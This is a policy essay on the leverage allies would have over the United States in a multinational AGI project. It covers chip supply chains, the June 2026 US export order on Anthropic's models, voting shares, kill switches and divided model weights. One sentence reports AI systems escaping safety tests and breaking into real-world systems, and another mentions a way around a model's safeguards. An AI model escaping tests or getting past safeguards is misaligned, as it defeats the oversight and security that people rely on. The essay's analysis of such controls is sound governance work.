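How quickly the shared project reaches its goal also matters. Intelsat achieved global coverage five years after its founding, before the other members had won better terms and a decade before Europe's Ariane rocket first flew. By the time Europe could launch its own satellites, the United States had made the choices it cared about most.

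## What could members of a multinational AGI project threaten to withhold?

Weaker members of a multinational AGI project could threaten to withhold access to their chip industries and their markets. The chips that train advanced AI systems depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, and American AI companies need foreign customers. The United States needed much less from abroad when it set up Intelsat. It needed other countries to provide ground stations, but no single refusal could have stopped the network.

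The United States would almost certainly be the dominant member, since it has the leading AI companies and most of the computing power. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and decide most matters alone. MacAskill argues that it would gain by sharing the cost, hiring people who might not help a purely American project, and getting first claim on scarce chips. It would also avoid whatever the allies might do if it went ahead without them. The United States would take part only if these benefits were worth more to it than the control it would give up.

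### What allies supply

The table gives rough estimates of how much each kind of withholding would hurt an American AI project.

| What allies could withhold | Main suppliers | When it would hurt | Could the United States replace it? | Could one ally do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | Netherlands | After a year or more | Not for many years | Yes, if it also cut off Taiwan and South Korea |
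| Finished AI chips | Taiwan | Within months | Partly, over several years | Yes |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Within months | Partly | Yes |
| Chipmaking chemicals | Japan | Within months | Partly, in a year or two | Yes, if it also cut off Taiwan and South Korea |
| Researchers | Many countries | Within months | Mostly | No |
| Money | Japan, Europe | Slowly | Yes | No |
| Sites for data centres | Many countries | At once, for computers already there | Yes, where it can find electricity | Only a large host |
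| Customers | European Union, Japan, Britain | Within months | No, but government money could make up for them | Only the European Union as a bloc |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It sells about fifty a year. A Dutch embargo would take effect slowly because chip factories could keep using their existing machines until they needed ASML's parts or engineers. Most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch would also have to cut off countries that were not part of the dispute. The United States could retaliate quickly because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego.

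The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and made nearly all the leading AI processors. It has begun production in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. Taiwan could therefore do more damage by withholding chips than any other supplier could, but it relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan could apply later.

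South Korea is in a stronger position. Two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. AI processors need this memory, and the only other large maker, the American company Micron, couldn't quickly replace their supply.

Withholding memory would slow the growth of US computing power sooner than withholding lithography machines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has AI chips with a total computing power of 100 and adds 10 a month. If it lost all its memory supplies and its manufacturers had two months' stock, the total would reach only 120 after a year, instead of 220. If it lost access to new lithography machines instead, the total would still reach 220, because each new machine takes a year to add to chip output.

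Japan makes about 90 percent of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers spread on silicon. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea, an ally. Korean chip production didn't stop, because companies used their stocks, found other suppliers and eventually got some export licences from Japan. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, lost much of their Korean business. A full embargo would have been much worse for South Korea, but even this mild restriction gave Korean companies a reason to find other suppliers.

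Allies supply relatively few of the leading AI researchers at American institutions. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about three-quarters of them had taken their first degree in the United States or China. All other countries, including India, supplied the remaining quarter.

The allied founders could threaten to withhold a lot of money. MacAskill writes that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the founders' combined 15 percent share of the project would cost them at least $150 billion. But the United States can get allied money without offering votes. In trade deals in 2025, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs.

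Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, argues that Europe could gain leverage by hosting data centres. AI companies are short of computing power. Anthropic, a leading American developer, had agreed by May 2026 to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity. A reader replied below the article that an American company must obey its government wherever its computers are. Both points can be right, because a host government can hurt the company by cutting the power to a data centre on its own soil, but it can't make the company keep serving the host country's citizens.

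Customers matter because the valuations of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The aftermath of the Snowden leaks suggests that lost business can change American policy. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the story broke, recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. The White House at first treated the leaks purely as a security matter, but once it recognised the commercial damage, it declassified a lot of information about surveillance, and in 2014 it issued new safeguards covering foreigners. No government had to threaten anything, because customers were already leaving. But a state-funded AGI project would depend less on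 sales than those technology companies did.

### Which threats would allies carry out?

MacAskill suggests that allies could use the chip supply chain as leverage, by refusing to sell to the United States or by selling to China instead. They could also ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build their own AGI programme, an "Airbus for AGI". Some could even threaten cyber attacks, strikes on data centres or war. MacAskill acknowledges that many of these threats look unlikely today.

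A supplier can force Washington to back down. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earth metals, and within weeks some carmakers were short of magnets. In July the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling chip design software to China, as part of a deal that restarted the metal exports. But China was a rival and didn't rely on American protection. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and SK Hynix and Samsung need American permission to send chipmaking equipment to their factories in China. A complete memory embargo would put both the troop presence and that permission at risk, so Washington might not believe a Korean government that threatened one.

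Smaller threats are more believable, especially when an ally would profit by carrying them out. The best example is refusing to help with American restrictions on China. Since 2019 the Dutch government has stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, largely because Washington asked. ASML and its Japanese and Korean counterparts would earn more if their governments refused to adopt the next restriction. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says export controls on frontier AI can't work without the active participation of these countries. Their governments also have reason to fear Chinese AI, so they probably wouldn't abandon the controls, but they could enforce them slowly or demand something in return.

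The other threats on the list are weaker. A democracy would struggle to stop its citizens from taking jobs abroad, and many of those citizens could apply to stay in the United States. Closing the European market would deprive European companies of tools they use. Since 2023, the European Union has had a legal procedure for restricting trade in response to coercion, but using it requires the support of a large majority of member governments. Threatening to attack American data centres would be reckless for an ally that relies on American forces for its defence.

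MacAskill argues that allies' threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little. Suppose the United States would lose 5 units of value by sharing control with partners, and 100 from an embargo by several allies. It should then accept partners if it thinks refusing them carries more than a 5 percent chance of an embargo. This is a good argument for why the United States might join, but a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards, when it might gain much more by overriding the project's rules than it would have by refusing partners. If an override would gain it 40 units, the same embargo would deter it only if the chance of one were above 40 percent.

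The answer also depends on what governments believe about AI. If American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, MacAskill thinks allies will be more willing to take extreme measures. But he also expects the United States to accept much larger losses in that case, so it isn't clear which side would gain bargaining power.

### Who lost access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed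 available.

The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and feared that people could use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Shamir thinks it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable for Americans as well and used export controls because they were available. The order may therefore not have been aimed at allies. It is useful as evidence of what happens to allies that depend on American permission, but it was not an override in the sense used here, because the United States was regulating an American company and no shared organisation had rules on the matter.

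Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance, reportedly lost access along with everyone else, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models (Digital Watch, *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*). The British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had been cut off (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Parts of the American National Security Agency also lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The European Union had secured access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only days before the order, after weeks of negotiation.

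The number of foreign institutions affected is harder to establish. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries. This figure is only a rough indication of the scale, because some of those institutions may not have had Mythos 5, and anyone could use Fable 5.

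The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The organisations that regained access first were all American. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and on 2 July Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still working with the government to include international partners.

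Under existing American rules, foreign customers had little reason to expect a licence requirement. The Commerce Department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and companies had relied on them since. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or use. The first legal challenge the firm describes came from a customer with employees in Canada, not from an allied government.

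### How allied governments responded

Allies mostly asked for an exception to the US restrictions on Anthropic's models. The European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The EU also lobbied for an exemption (Chandler, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*, 2026). At the G7 summit in Évian, French president Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving trusted partners access to the most advanced models (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Austria wanted the EU to look into hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026).

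Politicians also talked about depending less on the United States. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on a few American providers. But the accounts by Kerry, Chatham House and the German Marshall Fund mention no allied government that threatened to withhold machines, chips, money or market access.

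Allied complaints may have helped to end the restrictions, but the United States also had several reasons of its own to lift them. Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards in the meantime, American companies and agencies had lost a tool they used, and investors were worried about the whole industry. Shamir predicted on 19 June that the government would restore access, partly because Anthropic couldn't develop its models without its foreign employees. This may be the clearest sign of foreign leverage in the episode, but it was held by the employees rather than their governments.

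France announced the most specific changes. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised an additional €655 million in public AI investment, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* quotes him as saying that France could not rely on partners capable of cutting off access to Anthropic's model. He also announced a civil service AI assistant based on technology from the French company Mistral, and said the domestic intelligence agency would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product.

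These announcements came only four days after the American order, so French officials had probably prepared most of them earlier. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), dated 24 April, already describes a deal to equip 10,000 civil servants and an aim to reach 5.7 million. Maddyness reports that the June plan covered about one million, which may be an expansion or just the next step. Replacing the intelligence software will probably take several years, and Palantir says its contract is still in force (Landauro, *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*). The American order gave Lecornu a good argument for these policies, but there is no evidence that it caused them.

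Other possible effects are just as hard to attribute to the order. The Canadian developer Cohere told Bloomberg that it had received a "huge" number of inquiries since the order. Mistral was in talks with investors that could nearly double its valuation to €20 billion, but Bloomberg had reported the talks before the order. In July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that aims to create formal arrangements for access to advanced systems. The Commission had been negotiating over Mythos well before June, so it might have produced such a plan anyway.

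The action plan had not solved the problem by September. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it first, and ENISA still had no access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### What allies could do instead of joining

The least the allies would accept from an American-led project depends on what they could get outside it. The most ambitious alternative is a joint programme without the United States, but the allies have little computing power of their own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset, China 15 percent, and everyone else about 10 percent. The data covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity, and companies have built a great deal since, so the present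 shares could be somewhat different.

Allied plans are small compared with American companies' spending. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion (about $23 billion) fund for large computing centres called gigafactories. Meta, which Shamir says still trails OpenAI and Anthropic, is investing $125 billion in 2026. France's additional €655 million would pay for about eighteen days of the capacity Anthropic rents from xAI.

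Governments elsewhere are also spending separately, and Kerry counts 46 countries with public money in some 135 national AI projects. Shamir suggests pooling such efforts, as European countries did to build the Eurofighter combat aircraft. Even a pooled programme would probably need processors designed by American companies, and the United States could refuse to export them. The allies could respond by withholding memory chips and lithography machines, but both sides would then lose computing power, and the United States would start with much more of it. After the dispute over Symphonie, Europe took more than eleven years to fly its own rocket, and its rival was improving far more slowly than AI models are now.

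A second-best model is much easier to get. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Shamir thinks they and other available models are good enough for most current uses of AI. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the leading Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it can't make the developer release the next one. It may also hesitate to run Chinese software in sensitive systems.

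Allies could also buy access to American models, as most do now. A paper from the University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would improve on ENISA's arrangement with Anthropic, which an order from Washington undid within days. But Japan and West Germany had government agreements in 1974 that promised "equitable access" to American uranium enrichment, and the United States still changed the terms when its plants ran short of capacity.

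Countries can currently manage without the most advanced models. Shamir notes that European governments and infrastructure don't yet depend heavily on American AI, and cites one European legislator, Aura Salla, who thinks the security risks of Mythos and Fable outweigh their benefits to Europe. But without such models, the people defending hospitals and power grids may have worse tools than their attackers, and companies will fall behind if their foreign competitors use stronger AI.

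So the allies can still manage outside the project, but this could change quickly. If American models pull far ahead, the allies' alternatives to the project will get worse and they will have to put up with more overrides. Allies that want firm limits on the United States would therefore do better to bargain before they depend on its AI.

### What governments signed up to

Earlier in 2026 Carney proposed a coalition of middle powers for this kind of bargaining. Bergen and Nussbaum report that Britain, Canada, European countries, Japan and South Korea would share computing resources and use their companies in the supply chain as leverage. The coalition would address the biggest weakness of the allied threats, which is that few members can do much damage alone and none wants to face American retaliation without the others.

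On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of advanced AI models before release. They also asked members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign. The signatories were mainly concerned with safety, citing AI systems that had escaped safety tests and broken into real-world systems, and they didn't threaten to withhold anything.

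Twelve days later, the White House announced that 16 other countries had joined the United States to endorse the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. They promised to give researchers more access to advanced AI and to try new ways of funding science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and Singapore among the 16. Germany and Singapore had also signed the September call. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want both safety tests and better laboratories.

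Governments also kept working with the United States on supply chains. According to Kerry, the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative on secure supplies for AI, brought together 24 governments. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States announced an expansion of the initiative in late June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force. Officials must have planned the expansion before the order, so it doesn't show that members considered the order and decided to forgive it.

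Canada pursued several options at once, which makes sense for a country that wants better alternatives but can't yet do without the United States. Three days after Carney criticised dependence on American providers, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition on AI rules at the G7 summit. Canada supported the idea, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), although the summit produced no binding commitments. Canada then signed the September call.

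We can learn little from these agreements about how far the United States could go inside a shared AGI project. They require so little that a government could sign all of them without deciding whose side it would take in a serious dispute. But they suggest that Carney's coalition would be hard to assemble. Britain and Japan, two of the five countries or groups in the proposal, stayed out of the September call, as did France, one of the largest European powers.

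### Who could afford to leave

A country that left MacAskill's project would lose its vote and its right to buy the best chips. It would keep a share of the profits and could buy access to the project's AI, provided it stopped training advanced models and took no aggressive action against members. If it left to build a rival system, it would lose all trade related to AI. Members would therefore lose fairly little by leaving unless they started a competing project, which is what would worry the United States but would bring very heavy losses.

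Germany could probably manage outside the project if the rest of the European Union supported it. Together they have a large market, an AI developer in Mistral, and enough money to keep a programme going some distance behind the frontier. Germany also makes the mirrors for ASML's chipmaking machines. Leaving would still mean weaker AI for years and a quarrel with the United States, which guarantees Germany's defence. If Germany left without EU support, it would face much the same consequences and have far less to bargain with.

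The Netherlands has a monopoly no other member can match, but it couldn't build advanced AI by itself and would need Germany, Japan or South Korea to protect it from retaliation. It would be most effective as part of a European group. South Korea could hurt the United States fastest, and its threat to leave would get attention in Washington, but it would risk its protection against North Korea. Japan would similarly risk its protection against China. Both countries are more likely to stay and bargain over what they supply.

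Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have the least to withhold. Britain's expertise in testing AI is valuable, but its AI Security Institute needs American companies to give it models to test. Canada could contribute Cohere and plenty of electricity to a larger group. New Zealand's departure would have little effect on the project. These four countries share more intelligence with the United States than its other allies do, so American officials may listen to them in private, but Washington's order in June made no exception for them.

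## Would the limit still hold once the project was close to AGI?

South Korea, the Netherlands and the other suppliers can restrain the United States only while it needs what they make. A successful AGI project might end that need, which is the main way it differs from the IMF. In 1997 American officials could be fairly sure that more financial crises would follow Korea's and that they would again want other members' money and approval. Stone's theory relies on repeated dealings like these, because the dominant state holds back today to keep cooperation it will want later. If the United States seized sole control of a working AGI system, it might never need its partners, or have to override them, again.

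Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could replace international anarchy with hierarchy. Anarchy here means that no authority stands above states. A state at the top of a hierarchy would have much less reason to care what the others thought of its conduct.

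### How an approaching end weakens restraint

Suppose, with invented numbers, that allied cooperation is worth 10 a year to the dominant state, that the state discounts future gains at 5 percent a year, and that a serious override would end the cooperation. If cooperation could continue forever, it would be worth 200 today, so the state would pass up any override that gained it less than that. Now suppose there is some chance each year that the project succeeds and allied help stops mattering.

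| Chance each year that allied help stops mattering | Largest gain the dominant state would pass up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 5% | 95 |
| 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 9 |

The dominant state's restraint therefore weakens before AGI exists, depending on how soon its leaders expect it. Officials who thought AGI was a year or two away would give much less weight to allied goodwill than officials who thought it was twenty years away, even if the project were the same.

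Allied help might also become more valuable near the end of the project, for example if a shortage of memory chips were delaying the final training run. If cooperation were worth 40 a year instead of 10, the state would pass up gains of up to 128 at a 20 percent annual chance of success. Allied leverage could therefore peak shortly before AGI and then collapse. An ally that waited for the peak would have to guess the date, and if it guessed too late it would have no leverage left.

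The other members can follow this reasoning too. If they expect the dominant state to seize the project at the end, membership is worth less to them now, so they may contribute less or refuse to join. The dominant state then has less cooperation to lose and less reason to behave well in the meantime. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. When everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation can break down from the last round back to the first. Uncertainty about the date slows this breakdown, because no round is certain to be the last.

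The atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the closest precedent. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' work, and Britain sent scientists to the United States. In September 1944 they agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after the war unless both sides ended it. In 1946, after the bomb had been built and Roosevelt had died, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the American work. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreements. Britain repeated much of the work alone and tested its own bomb in 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also built a hydrogen bomb.

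The theory predicts this when a partner's help stops mattering, but it is a single case. The wartime agreements were also secret understandings between two leaders, which bind a successor less than a treaty does. And the bomb didn't free the United States from other states for long. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, helped by spies inside the American project.

### What allied officials could see

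Congress broke the promise to Britain openly, but allies in an AGI project might not learn of a seizure until it was complete. The strict secrecy needed to stop rivals from stealing the system would also limit what allied officials saw. Under the treaty that MacAskill drafted for Forethought in January 2026, most decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold. Security rules aren't among the listed exceptions, although a safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, might cover some of them.

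At the IMF, publicity can still restrain the dominant state after an override, because that state will have to deal with the same members again. If the United States tried to seize the AGI project, discovery would help only if it came in time to stop the seizure. Suppose a seizure takes ten weeks and allied officials have a 5 percent chance of noticing it each week. The United States gains 100 units if nobody notices. If somebody does, the seizure fails and the United States suffers a penalty.

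| Chance of noticing each week | Length of the seizure | Chance of noticing in time | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ten weeks | 40% | 149 |
| 20% | Ten weeks | 89% | 12 |
| 20% | Two weeks | 36% | 178 |

Better access for allied officials greatly reduces the necessary penalty, so they should probably bargain for access at least as hard as for votes. But if AI made everything happen five times faster and the officials noticed no more each week, they would need a larger penalty even with good access than they needed with poor access and a slow seizure.

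### Why the United States might still need its partners

All this assumes that AGI would quickly make its owner self-sufficient, which many people doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks other states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

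Fearon's argument concerns attempts to neutralise an opponent's nuclear weapons, so it is more reassuring for China and Russia than for the members of an American-led project. Of the eight other founders in MacAskill's plan, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and it carries them on American-made missiles. The slowness of production matters more to the allies, because an American AGI would still run on chips, and the United States would still need Dutch machines and Korean memory to make more of them. This would give the allies leverage after AGI until the United States could replace those supplies.

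Nobody knows how long that would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps advancing without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a substitute for Dutch lithography machines that would normally take ten years might take one. Factories and precision optics probably wouldn't speed up as much as research, so one year looks too short, but the Netherlands would be unwise to count on ten.

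Rival developers could also restrain the United States. If China were only a few months behind, the United States would still want its allies to keep chips and machines from China, and a partner it had mistreated could help China instead. But the project is meant to weaken this restraint. MacAskill wants it to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations, and they would have to accept checks that they weren't giving it the ability to automate much AI research.

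These rules make sense for reducing the danger from a race, but they make a seizure more attractive and leave the other members with less to fall back on. A member that wanted a fallback against the United States would have to build it before joining or persuade the project to allow it.

The members would be safest if AI progressed slowly, but then they would have less reason to form such a project. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make their AI systems do what people intend.

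A government that foresees a seizure can demand better terms before contributing anything, or ask for its benefits in advance. If there is a 40 percent chance that the United States will break its promise, a promised share worth 100 after AGI is worth 60 today, so an ally should prefer 61 now in money, technology or data centres on its own soil. Foreseeing a seizure protects members only if they receive something the United States can't easily take back, or if its promises will still bind it when it no longer needs the other members.

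### Could the United States outvote everyone?

Votes would matter a great deal if the project succeeded. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the project's governing board would by default ultimately decide how its AGI systems behaved, and how any systems built by those AGIs behaved. MacAskill's draft therefore requires a two-thirds majority for some major decisions, including which company builds AGI, when to deploy or release a model, what principles the AI must follow, and whether to amend the treaty.

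Votes are proportional to shares. The United States holds 52 percent, the eight other founders hold 15 percent between them, and the plan reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the limits on training and don't attack members. New members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 percent. If every share carries a vote, the founders together have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision against everyone else. The United States could also pass one without the other founders, since it needs only 14.7 more percentage points, which can come from any other voters.

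But companies don't get votes. If they buy the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares carry votes, and the United States alone has 67.5 percent of those votes.

| Which shares vote | United States | United States and all other founders |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% sold to companies | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Neither the reserved 10% nor the 23% | 77.6% | 100% |

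The reserved shares may well carry no vote, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and these shares also go to countries that never join. The United States has two thirds of the votes whenever at least 22 percent of the shares don't vote. If the reserved shares don't vote, companies would have to buy only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two thirds. The plan would also sell the 23 percent in stages. If unsold shares don't vote, as is normal in a company, the United States would start with two thirds and keep it until governments had bought more than one point. If the reserved shares don't vote either, it would keep two thirds until governments had bought more than eleven.

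MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would have to win over five allies, and any four could block it, however few shares they held. The draft treaty omits this rule, probably by oversight, since MacAskill describes the document as work in progress. Without the rule, the United States could use its 67.5 percent of the votes to decide everything on the reserved list and to amend the treaty itself. It would never have to override the rules, so its partners would have no breach to publicise or punish.

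Any government that joins should insist on the founders' rule or one like Intelsat's, which set the voting threshold a fixed margin above the largest member's share. If the United States held 67.5 percent of the votes, Intelsat's original margin of 12.5 points would raise the threshold to 80 percent. A simpler remedy would be to require two thirds of all shares, including non-voting ones, though companies could then make decisions impossible by buying too many non-voting shares.

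Countries outside the founding group would have little protection under any of these rules. Only those that account for more than 1 percent of the project's investment get a board seat. Half of the reserved shares are divided equally, so with 180 countries in good standing each would get about 0.03 percent, plus a little more according to its population. The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the votes, so they could outvote the rest of the world on everything. One reader of the plan called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes countries, which overstates those countries' votes because four of the founders are outside the Five Eyes. But the reader reasonably asked why China or most of Europe would accept such an arrangement.

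### Promises that outlast the need for partners

Better voting rules would still not stop a state that was ready to break them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to use a decisive AI advantage to destroy its adversaries as independent states, so that they don't start a war out of fear. Allies face a milder danger and can't plausibly threaten war, but they also have to judge whether a promise made now will hold once the United States is much stronger.

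Patell and Guest give two reasons the limit might not hold. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could change how much a penalty hurts. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's aims can change, either because an election brings in new leaders or because the prospect of dominance changes the current ones. An ally may trust the president who signs the treaty but not know who will hold office when the system works.

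Some apparent reassurances look weak on this analysis. Heavy American spending to set up the project would be poor evidence of good faith, even if partners took it as such. A government that planned a seizure would be at least as willing to pay, because it would have even more to gain from being trusted. Damage to its reputation might not deter it either. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, which may no longer matter, and American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to foreigners to benefit Americans. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but they doubt this would be enough to deter a seizure.

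They see more promise in the United States giving another country, in advance, the power to penalise it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy them. MacAskill's plan already contains much of this idea, because it places half of the project's computing power on the territory of other founders.

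Whether half is enough depends on how much the United States could do with the rest. Suppose its share of a jointly run system is worth 60 to it, and sole control of the whole system is worth 100. If sole control of half the computing power is worth 80, the United States gains from a seizure even after losing the other half, but not if that control is worth only 50. Nobody can calculate these values in advance, and better software would probably make the remaining half more useful over time. Patell and Guest also warn that a state with powerful enough AI might take the chips back by force. The hosts could destroy the chips at the first sign of a breach, so the United States would have to act against every host at once.

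### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's summary goes further and proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, including the American ones. This would put all the computing power at risk instead of half. He concedes in the footnotes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this", and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some chips and can destroy only its own. That version is more realistic, but the other founders couldn't disable the American chips.

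The founders would have to decide how many of them must agree to use the switches. If any one of eight allies could shut everything down, and each had a 2 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or under pressure, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 15 percent a year. Requiring four to act together would nearly remove this danger, as long as their mistakes were unrelated, but four governments would then have to agree quickly in a real emergency.

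The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a version in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres. The data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. An ally could then impose the penalty by doing nothing, which is easier for a hesitant government than ordering a shutdown.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent for such automatic penalties in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned although Russia and China objected. The procedure worked against a state much weaker than those enforcing it, so it is poor evidence that a similar one could bind the strongest member of a project.

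A kill switch would also protect the allies less than it appears to, because using it would destroy something they want. Suppose membership is worth 10 to an ally, and shutting the project down would leave it with 2. The ally would use the switch rather than accept a seizure that left it with nothing. But it wouldn't use the switch over an override that reduced the value of membership to 8, or over the next one that reduced it to 6. The United States could continue in this way until membership was worth little more than 2, so the switch would protect the allies much less against a gradual seizure than against a sudden one.

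The plan's other physical safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers have a reliable way to do this. Two points are enough to determine a straight line, and six are enough to determine a suitable curve. The project could hide the key to the weights in such a curve and give each of the nine founders one point. Any six founders could then recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

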